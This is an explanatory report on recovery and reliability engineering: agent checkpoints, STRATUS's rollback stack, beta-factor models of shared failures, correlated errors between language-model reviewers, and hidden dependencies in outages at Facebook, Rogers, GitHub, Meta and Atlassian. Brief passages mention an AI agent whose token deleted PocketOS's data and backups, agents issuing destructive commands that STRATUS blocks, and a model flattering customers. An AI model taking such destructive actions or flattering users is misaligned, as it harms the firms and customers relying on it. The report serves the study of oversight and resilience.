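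| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers that a file passed inspection, but the restart has rebuilt the file from an older template | 67% |
| The saved parts come from different moments | The conversation resumes after the tests, but the files date from before the repair that was tested | 28% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent writes to a saved list of staff, one of whom has left | 11% |
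| The agent acts differently the second time | It reruns a random selection of tests, which now misses a defect | 68% |
| The agent has no record of something it did outside | It requests a new access key twice and loses track of the first | 2% |

These percentages count mismatches that could change a task's outcome, whether or not they caused harm. The last percentage probably underestimates the rate in business use, because most of the benchmark tasks involved local files and simulated environments, and few involved paying or contacting anyone.

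E2B had neither of the first two failures, because it saves files and memory together. It still had the other three, so larger snapshots solve only part of the problem.

### Why a payment can happen twice

An agent cannot ensure that it pays exactly once just by choosing when to save its progress. If it pays before recording the payment, a crash between the two steps leaves no record, and the agent pays again when it restarts. If it records the payment first, a crash between the steps means it never pays.

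Wu and colleagues tested agents that acted before recording the action and agents that recorded it first, on 96 tasks that involved making payments, sending messages or changing resources. They forced a failure between the two steps each time. Acting first went wrong in 90 tasks, and recording first in 93. In normal use, a failure would rarely happen between the two steps. If an agent crashes about once every 100 hours and takes ten seconds between paying and saving the record, about one payment in 36,000 is at risk of being made twice. A firm that makes 100,000 payments a month would still make about three duplicates.

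The usual remedy is for the agent to give each payment a unique number and for the payment service to pay only once for each number. The agent has to save the number in a checkpoint before its first attempt. Otherwise it will generate a new number after a restart, and the service will treat the retry as a new payment. With the number saved, the agent can safely retry if it crashes before recording the payment. Many services that agents use don't offer this protection. For those, the firm needs a log that survives a rollback and that the agent checks before it acts.

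### STRATUS and its undo stack

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds undo into a team of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud systems without human help. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, but neither may change anything. A third carries out the repair, and a fourth reverses it if it doesn't help.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

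The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair of up to 20 commands, STRATUS records the state of the system. If the repair doesn't raise the severity score, STRATUS keeps it. Otherwise, it reverses the whole repair. It saves each change on a *stack*, a list from which it always takes the newest entry first, so it undoes the commands in reverse order.

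Chen and colleagues call this condition *transactional no-regression*. To prove that it holds, suppose the severity is 15 when STRATUS starts. Each repair it keeps leaves the score the same or lower, and each repair it reverses returns the score to its previous value, so after any number of attempts the score is at most 15. In one of their examples, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and STRATUS returns it to 15. Another repair raises it from 15 to 22 before bringing it down to 11, and STRATUS keeps that repair.

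The guarantee does not cover the repair period, so customers would still have experienced the 30. The proof also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. In a live system, customers and other programs also change the system, and the original fault may spread while the agent is working.

STRATUS refuses or replaces irreversible commands. When an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup volume instead. This matters because the severity score would miss some of the worst mistakes. Deleting a backup that nobody is using sets off no alert and makes no machine unhealthy, so STRATUS would keep the change if it relied on the score alone. Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may not recognise every destructive command, and that some effects outside the system would need compensating actions.

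STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with each model Chen and colleagues tried (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3). They credit much of its success on complex problems to its undo feature, because an agent that can reverse a failed repair can safely try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, recommends rules that allow operators to roll back agents' actions, but it cites only the STRATUS study in support. Benchmarks also leave out the customers who would be placing orders during a real outage while the agent made and reversed its changes.

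## What makes a recovery route independent, and how much is partial independence worth?

PocketOS had backups, but the token that let an agent delete the company's data also let it delete the backups. To judge a recovery route, engineers need to know the chance that it fails *given that the main system has failed*. The route is independent if that chance is no higher than at any other time.

P(both fail) = P(main system fails) × P(route fails, given that the main system has failed)

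Suppose a main system and its fallback are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If the fallback is down for half of the main system's downtime, both are down for about 44 hours a year.

Checking the fallback on ordinary days won't reveal this problem. Half of the dependent fallback's downtime occurs during the main system's failures, so on ordinary days it is down only about 0.5% of the time. The independent one is down 1% of the time on those days, so an engineer who compared the two then would choose the wrong one.

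### What two routes can share

| Shared item | An event that could stop both routes |
|---|---|
| Code | A bug in a library that both programs use |
| Data | A malformed record that crashes every program that reads it |
| Network | A bad routing change that cuts off the whole site |
| Sign-in | An outage that locks staff out of both systems |
| Credentials | A key that expires, or that an attacker steals |
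| Power | A failure in the building that houses both |
| Supplier | A bankruptcy or a government order |
| Capacity | A surge in requests that overloads the servers behind both |
| Staff | The illness of the one engineer who understands both |

Some shared items are several steps away from either route. To find them, engineers can draw a diagram of what each route needs, and what those things need in turn. For example, a shop answers customers' questions with a language model from supplier A, and an engineer can switch to supplier B. A program called the gateway passes questions to the models, and a key store holds the passwords that programs use. In this diagram, an arrow means "needs":

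- main route → gateway, supplier A, order database
- fallback → gateway, supplier B, order database, switch
- gateway → key store
- order database → key store
- supplier A → cloud company X
- supplier B → cloud company X
- switch → staff sign-in

The engineers start at each route, follow the arrows to the end, and list everything they pass. The gateway, the order database, the key store and cloud company X appear on both lists. The first two are obvious from the top two lines, but the other two appear only a step further along the arrows.

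If the key store is down 0.05% of the time, both routes are down at least that often, however reliable the two suppliers are. Only the fallback depends on staff sign-in, so a sign-in failure doesn't stop the main route, but the dependency makes the fallback less reliable.

The diagram won't show whether two separately written programs contain the same mistake, or whether a fallback with enough capacity on an ordinary day will have enough when it has to serve all the main system's customers.

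### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers have the same problem with valves and sensors, and often estimate its size with the *beta-factor model*. Each of two routes is unavailable with probability *q*, and a share β of that unavailability comes from events that stop both. The chance that both are unavailable is then approximately

((1 − β)q)² + βq

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers shared events. With q = 1% and β = 10%, the sum is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.11%, compared with 0.01% under full independence. Shared events account for more than nine-tenths of these joint failures, even though they cause only a tenth of each route's failures.

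Improving each route separately therefore does little for the joint failures.

| Situation | Both routes down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full independence | 0.010% | 0.9 |
| β = 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 |
| β = 10%, then engineers halve each route's separate failures | 0.102% | 8.9 |
| β = 10%, then engineers add a third route that the same events stop | 0.100% | 8.8 |
| β = 10%, then engineers halve the shared failures | 0.058% | 5.1 |

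Halving the separate failures of both routes could take a year of work and would cut joint downtime by about half an hour, compared with more than four hours for halving the shared failures.

Partial independence is still worth a lot. Without a fallback, the service would be down for 88 hours a year instead of 9.5. Even a fallback with β = 50% would halve the downtime. But it would be a mistake to multiply 1% by 1% and promise customers only 53 minutes of downtime a year, because that calculation assumes full independence.

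A less reliable fallback can also be the better one if it is more independent. If a fallback shares nothing with the main system but is down 5% of the time, both are down together 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year. That is less than half the joint downtime with the fallback that is down 1% of the time but has a β of 10%.

### Where β comes from

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, estimate β with a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes the checklist as 37 questions about eight kinds of defence against shared failures, with scores that add up to a value for β.

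Industries that own thousands of similar valves or sensors can also count how often these components fail together. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* separates the root cause of a shared failure from its *coupling factor*, whatever lets the cause reach both components. If two routes fail because a security certificate expires, the expiry is the root cause and their use of the same certificate is the coupling factor. Engineers may not be able to prevent every expiry, but they can give the routes separate certificates with different expiry dates.

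Neither method works as well for software. A valve design may stay the same for twenty years, but a web service may change twenty times in a week, so last year's failures may no longer predict future ones. If two routes run identical code and receive the same bad input, a bug will usually stop both, so β for that fault is close to 100%. There are also few joint failures to count. If a main system has failed 20 times and its fallback was down for two of those failures, the best estimate of the overlap is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

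Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that life-critical programs fail independently. Suppose two programs may fail together only once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident that they meet this target, engineers would have to run them for three billion hours without a joint failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one machine.

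### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Independence is easier to test in programs that fail more often. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method was meant to make software very reliable, on the assumption that separate authors make separate mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight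 and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

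The results for individual programs show why the conditional probability matters. Program 8 failed on 323 of the million inputs, and program 20 failed on every one of those. Program 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for program 8, even though it failed on only 936 inputs overall, or 0.09%. Program 22 would have been a much better backup. It failed on 9,656 inputs, the most of any program, but on only 36 of the 323 where program 8 failed.

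Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed at that stage all involved programs from both universities, so they can't have come from a single teacher or campus.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, with too little testing, on too small a problem. In a UCLA study with more rigorous methods, six teams had each written a program, and of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

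In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They found no test of independence in the UCLA publications. They also pointed out that UCLA's 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group including one of the critics had tested 20 programs from four universities and found that the programs' failures were not independent either.

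Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence. Their critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures. Showing that would require an experiment comparing processes, and the reply says nobody had done one.

The two sides are closer on whether voting is useful. Knight and Leveson never denied that it was, and their figures show a large benefit. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three voting programs failed on about 40. Full independence would have reduced that to about one. Voting therefore made the programs roughly 18 times as reliable, while a calculation that assumed independence would have predicted more than 600 times.

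### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI has made it easy to write the same program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agent systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115.

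Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting could not remove the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Ron and colleagues emphasise that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, but 10,296 of those contain at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed on their own, so the majority in those groups was always correct.

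In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

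### Availability and judgement

These experiments measure whether programs give wrong answers together. Ron and colleagues note that they did not test network outages or other run-time failures. A fallback that keeps running when the main system stops is independent in *availability*, but it may still make the same mistakes as the main system, in which case it is not independent in *judgement*.

| Fallback for an AI model | When the main model goes down | When the main model is wrong |
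|---|---|---|
| The same model in another region | Works if the fault stays in one region | Usually makes the same mistake |
| The same model through another cloud company | Works unless the developer withdraws the model | Usually makes the same mistake |
| Another developer's model | Works unless the two share a cloud company or too many customers switch at once | Often makes the same mistake |
| A simple program on the firm's own machines | Works unless it needs something else that has failed | Makes different mistakes, but can handle fewer requests |

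A firm that wants a second model only for outages should worry mainly about availability. A supplier's outage is usually unrelated to how hard the customers' questions are, so the second model will make about as many mistakes as usual. The second model's judgement matters more if the firm withdraws the main model because of its answers. For example, if the main model has been flattering customers, the firm needs to check that the replacement doesn't do the same.

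A reviewer needs independent judgement most of all, because its job is to catch the first model's mistakes. It also has to be running, because if it goes down, the firm must either stop work or let answers through unchecked.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

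Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying design or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

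These percentages are the share of questions both models got wrong on which their answers matched, not the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. Matching wrong answers are especially dangerous in a system that compares two models, because they look like confirmation, whereas different wrong answers would at least raise an alarm.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often newer models are wrong together. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the preferred answer was known. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.

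If two judges have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(second is wrong, given that the first is wrong) = p + ρ(1 − p)

With p = 8% and ρ = 0.56, this is about 60%, compared with 8% if the judges were independent. The correlation plays nearly the same role here as β does in the beta-factor model.

Buying from a second company seems to help less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that when two copies of one model attempted the same missions, both failed on 90% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company didn't reduce it further. One of the substitute models was weaker, so the experiment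 can't separate the effect of a different design from that of lower ability. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company increased models' agreement on wrong answers, but only by about two percentage points on Helm.

Adding more models also has limits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. These 17 problems resemble the shared events in the beta-factor model, because no way of choosing among the models' answers could have got them right. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate the measured rate.

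A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

How surprising such overlaps are depends on what one expects from independent models. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the measured excess overlap changes with the definition of independence and with the models and questions sampled. For example, all seven AI systems in the medical benchmark *ClinEdge* (2026) failed on 11 of 32 patient cases, but this is weaker evidence of shared faults than it sounds, because the cases were hard and most systems failed most of them. Any two systems would have agreed on 67% of pass-or-fail results by chance, and they actually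 agreed on 74%.

For a firm that needs a reviewer, how often two models fail together matters more than why. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. If both models fail because the question is hard, the customer still gets a wrong answer that nobody catches. The cause does matter when the firm looks for a remedy. A different model may avoid a fault that comes from shared training data, but it is less likely to help with a question that is hard for every model.

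### Choosing a model as reviewer

Hossain and colleagues also tested small models whose weights anyone can download. These models' errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models, but they were right only about 66% of the time. The table uses these averages to estimate what would happen if a second model reviewed 1,000 decisions by a leading model that gets 80 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, out of 80 | Correct decisions disputed, out of 920 |
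|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 | 32 |
| A small model | 44 | 304 |
| An imaginary independent model, right 92% of the time | 74 | 74 |

The small model catches more errors because it makes fewer of the same ones, but only about one in eight of its objections is justified. That rate may be acceptable if a wrong decision could cost $100,000 and a person can check each objection in two minutes. For routine customer questions, the other leading model is probably the better choice, although it misses more than half of the errors.

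A reviewer can also make a weak model look better than it is. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, so a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the reviewing model had given the same wrong answer. This overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the reviewer, especially those from the same company.

None of these benchmarks contains a firm's own questions, but the firm can measure the overlap itself. It can collect 100 questions that its staff found the first model got wrong, give them to the second model, and count how many that model also gets wrong. If the count is 60, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%. The firm should also give the second model some questions that the first got right, to see how many correct answers it would wrongly flag.

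To measure availability, the firm can send both suppliers a small test request every minute and record the failures. If supplier A was down for 40 hours in a year and supplier B was down for two of those hours, B was unavailable for 5% of the time the firm needed it, even if it was down for only 0.5% of the year.

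## How do hidden dependencies get into recovery routes, and how are they removed?

A diagram of what a recovery route needs can include only the dependencies that engineers know about. OpenAI discovered a hidden one during an outage in December 2024, when its engineers needed an overloaded control plane to remove the program that was overloading it. Facebook and the Canadian telecoms company Rogers had already discovered hidden dependencies during larger outages.

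### Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook, now Meta, connects its data centres through a private network called the backbone. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the backbone's available capacity, and the command took down every connection in the network. A program that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about that program, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its post, so outsiders know little more about the cause.

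An automatic safety measure then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which turn its sites' names into network addresses, sit in smaller facilities around the world. Each facility announces its servers' addresses to the rest of the internet, but withdraws the announcement if it loses contact with the data centres. Withdrawing makes sense when one facility has a bad connection, because users can go to another. This time every facility lost contact and withdrew its announcement, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

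The failure also disrupted the recovery route in several places:

- Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or through the *out-of-band* network, a separate connection meant for managing equipment when the normal one is down. Facebook does not explain why both failed.
- Many of the internal tools for investigating outages needed DNS, so they stopped working too.
- Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where it took time to activate the procedures for letting them in. The routers were also designed to be hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them.

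Data Center Dynamics reports that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use a security login that ran on Facebook's own systems. Facebook's post attributes the delay at the data centres to deliberate security measures and does not mention broken locks. Both accounts may be right, because they describe different sites. Entry to some buildings probably depended on the failed network, but it is less clear that this delayed the repair.

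Once the backbone was back, the engineers restored services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches. They had practised restoring services this way in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a whole data centre or region offline. No drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone, so the company had not rehearsed the loss of access that came before the restart.

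### Rogers's outage of 8 July 2022

Rogers's engineers lost access before they knew what was wrong. The fullest account is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator. It relies mainly on Rogers's own answers, and the published version has many redactions.

Rogers was upgrading its core, the central network that carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 am Eastern time, staff tidying up the settings of a router at the edge of the core deleted a filter. The filter had kept such routers from sending the core routers the internet's full routing tables, which list paths to other networks. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept, so they ran out of memory and processing power and began to crash within two minutes. More than 12 million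 customers lost service.

Engineers normally diagnosed and repaired routers through a management network, but that network ran over the core that had just failed, and the operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff also used Rogers's own phone and internet services, so they struggled to contact one another. They reached the operations centre about two hours after the deletion. Almost five hours after the deletion, Rogers was sending other operators' SIM cards to remote sites so that its staff there could make calls.

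Without access to the routers' error logs, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They suspected two of the several changes Rogers had made that night, and at first they concentrated on the core routers, which had crashed, rather than the edge routers that were flooding them. Rogers restored service gradually through the evening and the next morning, until about 26 hours after the deletion. The lost access delayed the diagnosis at Rogers, whereas OpenAI's engineers had known the cause within minutes but needed hours to apply the fix.

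The outage also weakened a fallback for emergency calls. A phone that finds no signal from its own company can use another company's network to call 911. But Rogers's radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to them and did not look for another network. Some newer phones searched for one anyway, and some Rogers customers

### How success lowered Rogers's risk rating

The deletion was part of the sixth of seven phases in the upgrade. Rogers had rated the first change as high risk. Its algorithm took earlier successes into account, so it rated later changes as medium risk and the deletion as low risk. Staff did not have to test low-risk changes in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people.

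Five successes are weak evidence even when the changes are alike. If each change has a 10% chance of causing an outage, the chance that five in a row succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. These changes were also different from one another, so successful changes to other settings did not show that it was safe to delete this filter.

In a staged rollout, engineers also treat early success as a reason to continue, but they are applying the same change to more machines. Rogers applied different changes in each phase, so it needed to rate each change by what it could break. Xona Partners conclude that Rogers's new rating method would have classified the deletion as high-risk, but warn that the method is complex and that only use will show how well it works.

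Rogers has also limited the number of routes its routers accept, built a physically separate management network, bought backup connections from other companies and given its incident staff SIM cards from other operators. It planned to spend $261 million on separate cores for mobile and fixed-line traffic, so that a similar fault would stop only one of them. CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator to the company, records that Rogers confirmed it had carried out all the recommended measures.

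### How dependencies get in

Rogers could have found its main dependency by tracing the management network's connections. Other dependencies are harder to see because they arrive in ordinary software changes. GitHub, which stores source code for millions of programmers, keeps its own code on github.com, so an outage could cut it off from the code it needs for a repair. GitHub has long known this, and it keeps a copy elsewhere for writing fixes, along with finished versions for rollbacks.

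GitHub worries more about the scripts that install changes. In its example, a failure of its MySQL databases stops github.com from supplying software downloads. To repair the databases, engineers have to run a script on each database machine that changes its settings. The script could depend on github.com in three ways:

- In a *direct dependency*, the script downloads a tool from github.com. The download fails, so the script can't finish.
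- In a *hidden dependency*, the tool is already on the machine, but it checks github.com for updates whenever it starts. If it gets no answer, it may stop with an error or wait forever.
- In a *transient dependency*, the script calls another internal service, which tries to download a tool from github.com. The service fails, and so does the script. (Engineers more often call this a transitive dependency.)

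A programmer may create a hidden dependency without touching the recovery route. At Meta, simple upgrades from Python 2 to Python 3 made recovery tools depend on obscure services. Permission checks made emergency tools depend on the company's web front end. A shared logging library became able to crash the tools that manage containers, the packages in which Meta runs most of its software.

Many of these changes were good ideas on their own. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, gives the example of teams that stop running their own databases and use a central team's instead. This saves work, but the teams now all depend on the central team's service, which may in turn depend on theirs.

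Such loops can also defeat separate backups. In March 2026 a change to Discord's voice-call system created a circular dependency, according to InfoQ's *Discord Reveals How a Hidden Circular Dependency Triggered Its March Voice Outage*. Each part had its own failover protection, but Discord had assumed the parts would fail independently, which corresponds to a β close to zero in the beta-factor model. When one part degraded, it impaired the parts needed to recover it.

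### GitHub's dependency filter

GitHub used to ask each team to review its own scripts for circular dependencies, but teams often found them only during an incident. Completely blocking github.com on a database machine would have shown whether a script still worked without it, but it would also have interfered with the machine's work, because these machines keep serving customers while engineers update them.

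In 2026 GitHub described a way to block only the script. It uses *eBPF*, a technology for running small programs inside the core of the Linux operating system, where they can inspect or redirect network traffic.

1. The deployment system puts the script into its own *cgroup*, a group of running programs that Linux can control separately from the rest of the machine. Programs outside the group keep their normal network access.
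2. An eBPF program redirects the group's DNS lookups to a filter on the same machine. GitHub filters names because its network addresses change too often for engineers to maintain a list of them.
3. The filter compares each requested name with a list of forbidden ones. If the script, or a tool it has started, looks up github.com, the filter tells a second eBPF program to block the request.
4. The system also records which running program made each lookup. Every DNS request carries an identifying number, so the filter can match a blocked request to that program and retrieve the full command that started it.
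5. The filter writes a warning with the forbidden name and the command, and the team that owns the script can then remove the dependency.

Suppose the database script starts a backup tool that checks for updates. A reviewer of the script sees only the tool's name, because the update check is in the tool's own code. A new version may also have added the check after the review. The filter catches the check the next time the script runs and the tool looks up github.com. This can happen while github.com is working and the team has time to fix the problem.

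If the script calls an internal service on another machine, the filter cannot stop that service from reaching github.com, because the service is outside the cgroup. To catch this kind of transient dependency, engineers would have to add the internal service to the forbidden list. GitHub's system records every name that a deployment looks up, so engineers can see which services to investigate.

The filter also detects only what happens during a particular run. If a script downloads a new copy of a tool only when the local copy is damaged, it may run safely for years and then fail in an emergency. GitHub expects the filter to miss some circular dependencies. It finished rolling out the system after six months but has not published how many dependencies it found.

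### Meta's BellJar

GitHub's engineers have to list what they want to block. Meta has thousands of services, so nobody could list everything a recovery might accidentally depend on. Its BellJar system therefore blocks everything by default and lets engineers add back what they believe they need.

Meta describes each BellJar test as an attempt to rebuild a service from empty machines. BellJar supplies virtual machines and blocks all their network traffic, including traffic between programs on the same machine. The service's owners then list the systems the recovery may use, such as DNS or one storage cluster. They also supply the commands an engineer would type during a recovery and a way to check whether the rebuilt service is healthy. The test passes if the commands produce a healthy service using only the permitted systems.

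Owners usually begin by letting the recovery use every system, then remove systems until it fails. Many discover dependencies they hadn't known about. They can then run the test automatically on each new version before releasing it, so a Python upgrade that adds a dependency causes a failed test instead of a longer outage. Each time the test passes, BellJar also updates the written recovery instructions to match the commands that worked.

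Systems can depend on each other in a loop even if each one passes its test. Suppose the program that starts containers needs storage, storage needs the service that issues security certificates, and the certificate service needs the program that starts containers. Each test passes because BellJar supplies the one system that test permits. But if all three are down together, none can start. Meta combines the lists from different teams into one diagram to look for such loops.

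BellJar is also better at finding what a service needs to start than what it needs afterwards. According to Meta's *Untangling Dependencies @ Scale*, test authors may leave out functions that other teams consider critical, because they don't always know which ones those are. Meta now watches the calls its services make in normal operation. When it finds a risky call that a test has missed, it asks the owners to add it to the test.

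GitHub's filter works on real machines during real deployments and needs little from the teams that own the scripts. BellJar needs separate machines and a complete recovery procedure, but it can find dependencies that nobody suspected. A company with a few dozen services could start by recording every name its scripts look up, as GitHub does, and build full recovery tests only for the services that everything else needs.

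### Atlassian's plan to rebuild everything

Atlassian considered a more extreme failure, the loss of its whole platform. Most of its services run on an internal system called Micros, which handles more than 5,000 deployments a day. In 2021 Micros needed Artifactory, a store of ready-built software, to deploy anything. But Artifactory ran on Micros, so if both had gone down, neither could have restarted.

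In 2022 Atlassian began a four-year programme to remove circular dependencies. It surveyed hundreds of service owners and separated hard dependencies, which a service needs in order to work, from soft ones, such as logging, without which it still works but less well. There were too many loops to study one by one, so the team planned for rebuilding the entire platform, since being able to do that would mean it could also carry out any smaller recovery.

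The team arranged the platform in layers, with the cloud provider AWS at the bottom, then networks and sign-in systems, then deployment systems, and products such as Jira at the top. A service may have hard dependencies only on lower layers. If every service follows this rule, hard dependencies cannot form a loop, because a loop would have to lead back up.

Atlassian's existing services broke the rule badly. Its network was in layer 4, but the code for rebuilding the network was stored in programs in layers 17 and 36. In March 2023, 40 people from 26 teams spent eight hours talking through a recovery from a complete outage. The exercise covered six and a half days of simulated recovery work, after which parts of the platform would still have been down.

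The team spent six months moving Artifactory to another deployment system. It also built a simpler version of Micros for the lowest layers and moved Micros itself onto it by July 2025. When Atlassian built a separate cloud for US government customers, it had to create the lower layers from scratch. This was a useful test of the design, but the engineers had time to plan and no customers waiting for service to return.

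Atlassian reports that the programme removed hundreds of circular dependencies, but it has not described an outage that the programme shortened. Its services also still share one large dependency, AWS. The layers show the order in which Atlassian can rebuild its platform on AWS, but they don't help with recovery while AWS is down.

### Should a recovery route be for emergencies only?

Atlassian's team decided to avoid special procedures for disasters where it could. It argues that an emergency route can break without anyone noticing, whereas engineers quickly notice when something they use every day stops working. Atlassian copies its most important code to a simple store on AWS and has its normal builds read from that store. If the copying fails, engineers find out the next time they try to build something.

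Daily use also has a drawback, because every normal build now depends on the store. If the main code system and the store are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, a build that needs both can run only 99.8% of the time. Atlassian accepts slightly less reliable daily builds to get a recovery route that is more likely to work in a disaster.

Meta argues for emergency-only routes. It has too many circular dependencies to remove them all easily, and a team that replaces a shared system with its own may end up with something less reliable. Meta therefore asks teams to enable optional functions only when their dependencies are available. A critical function may keep a circular dependency if it has an alternative way to start, called an "escape hatch", that the team tests continually.

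The service that distributes programs to Meta's machines once became overloaded. To add capacity, engineers had to start more copies of it, but new copies needed to download programs from the overloaded service. Engineers had found this circular dependency in advance and had a tested way around it. Meta believes such outages could otherwise have lasted hours or days.

Atlassian makes exceptions too. If its normal logging system fails, the services in the lowest layers can send their logs to a small emergency system. Atlassian sends this system a trickle of artificial logs to check that it works.

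Using a recovery route every day makes sense when it can do the normal job without using too many resources, as a second copy of the code can. Reserving it for emergencies makes more sense when daily use would be wasteful or dangerous. Cloudflare, for example, needed a login that bypasses the usual security checks, and such a login is dangerous to use every day.

### Cloudflare's backup authorisation routes

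Cloudflare protects its internal tools with the same security products it sells. During its outages in late 2025, those products blocked some employees from the tools they needed for the repair. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and only to a limited set of tools.

Customers had a similar problem on 18 November. They had to pass Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, to sign in to the dashboard where they change their settings. Turnstile failed in the outage. According to Cloudflare, customers could not change their settings unless they were already signed in or had an access token for making changes through a program.

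Engineers then reviewed the tools they would need to see what was happening, find the cause and make changes. Cloudflare reports that they built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services, supported by emergency scripts and network connections. They practised using these routes in an engineering-wide drill in April 2026.

Those 18 routes are for Cloudflare's staff. Its report on the finished work does not mention a backup sign-in for customers. A customer can prepare by storing an access token outside Cloudflare and checking that it still works, but anyone who steals the token can also change the customer's settings.

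### The security cost of emergency access

Every emergency route is also a possible way in for attackers. The routes that Cloudflare opened to more employees bypass part of its normal protection, so attackers now have more people to steal access from. Facebook used this argument to defend its slow recovery in 2021. Its strict security delayed the repair, but the company preferred better daily protection to faster recovery from an event it expected to be rare.

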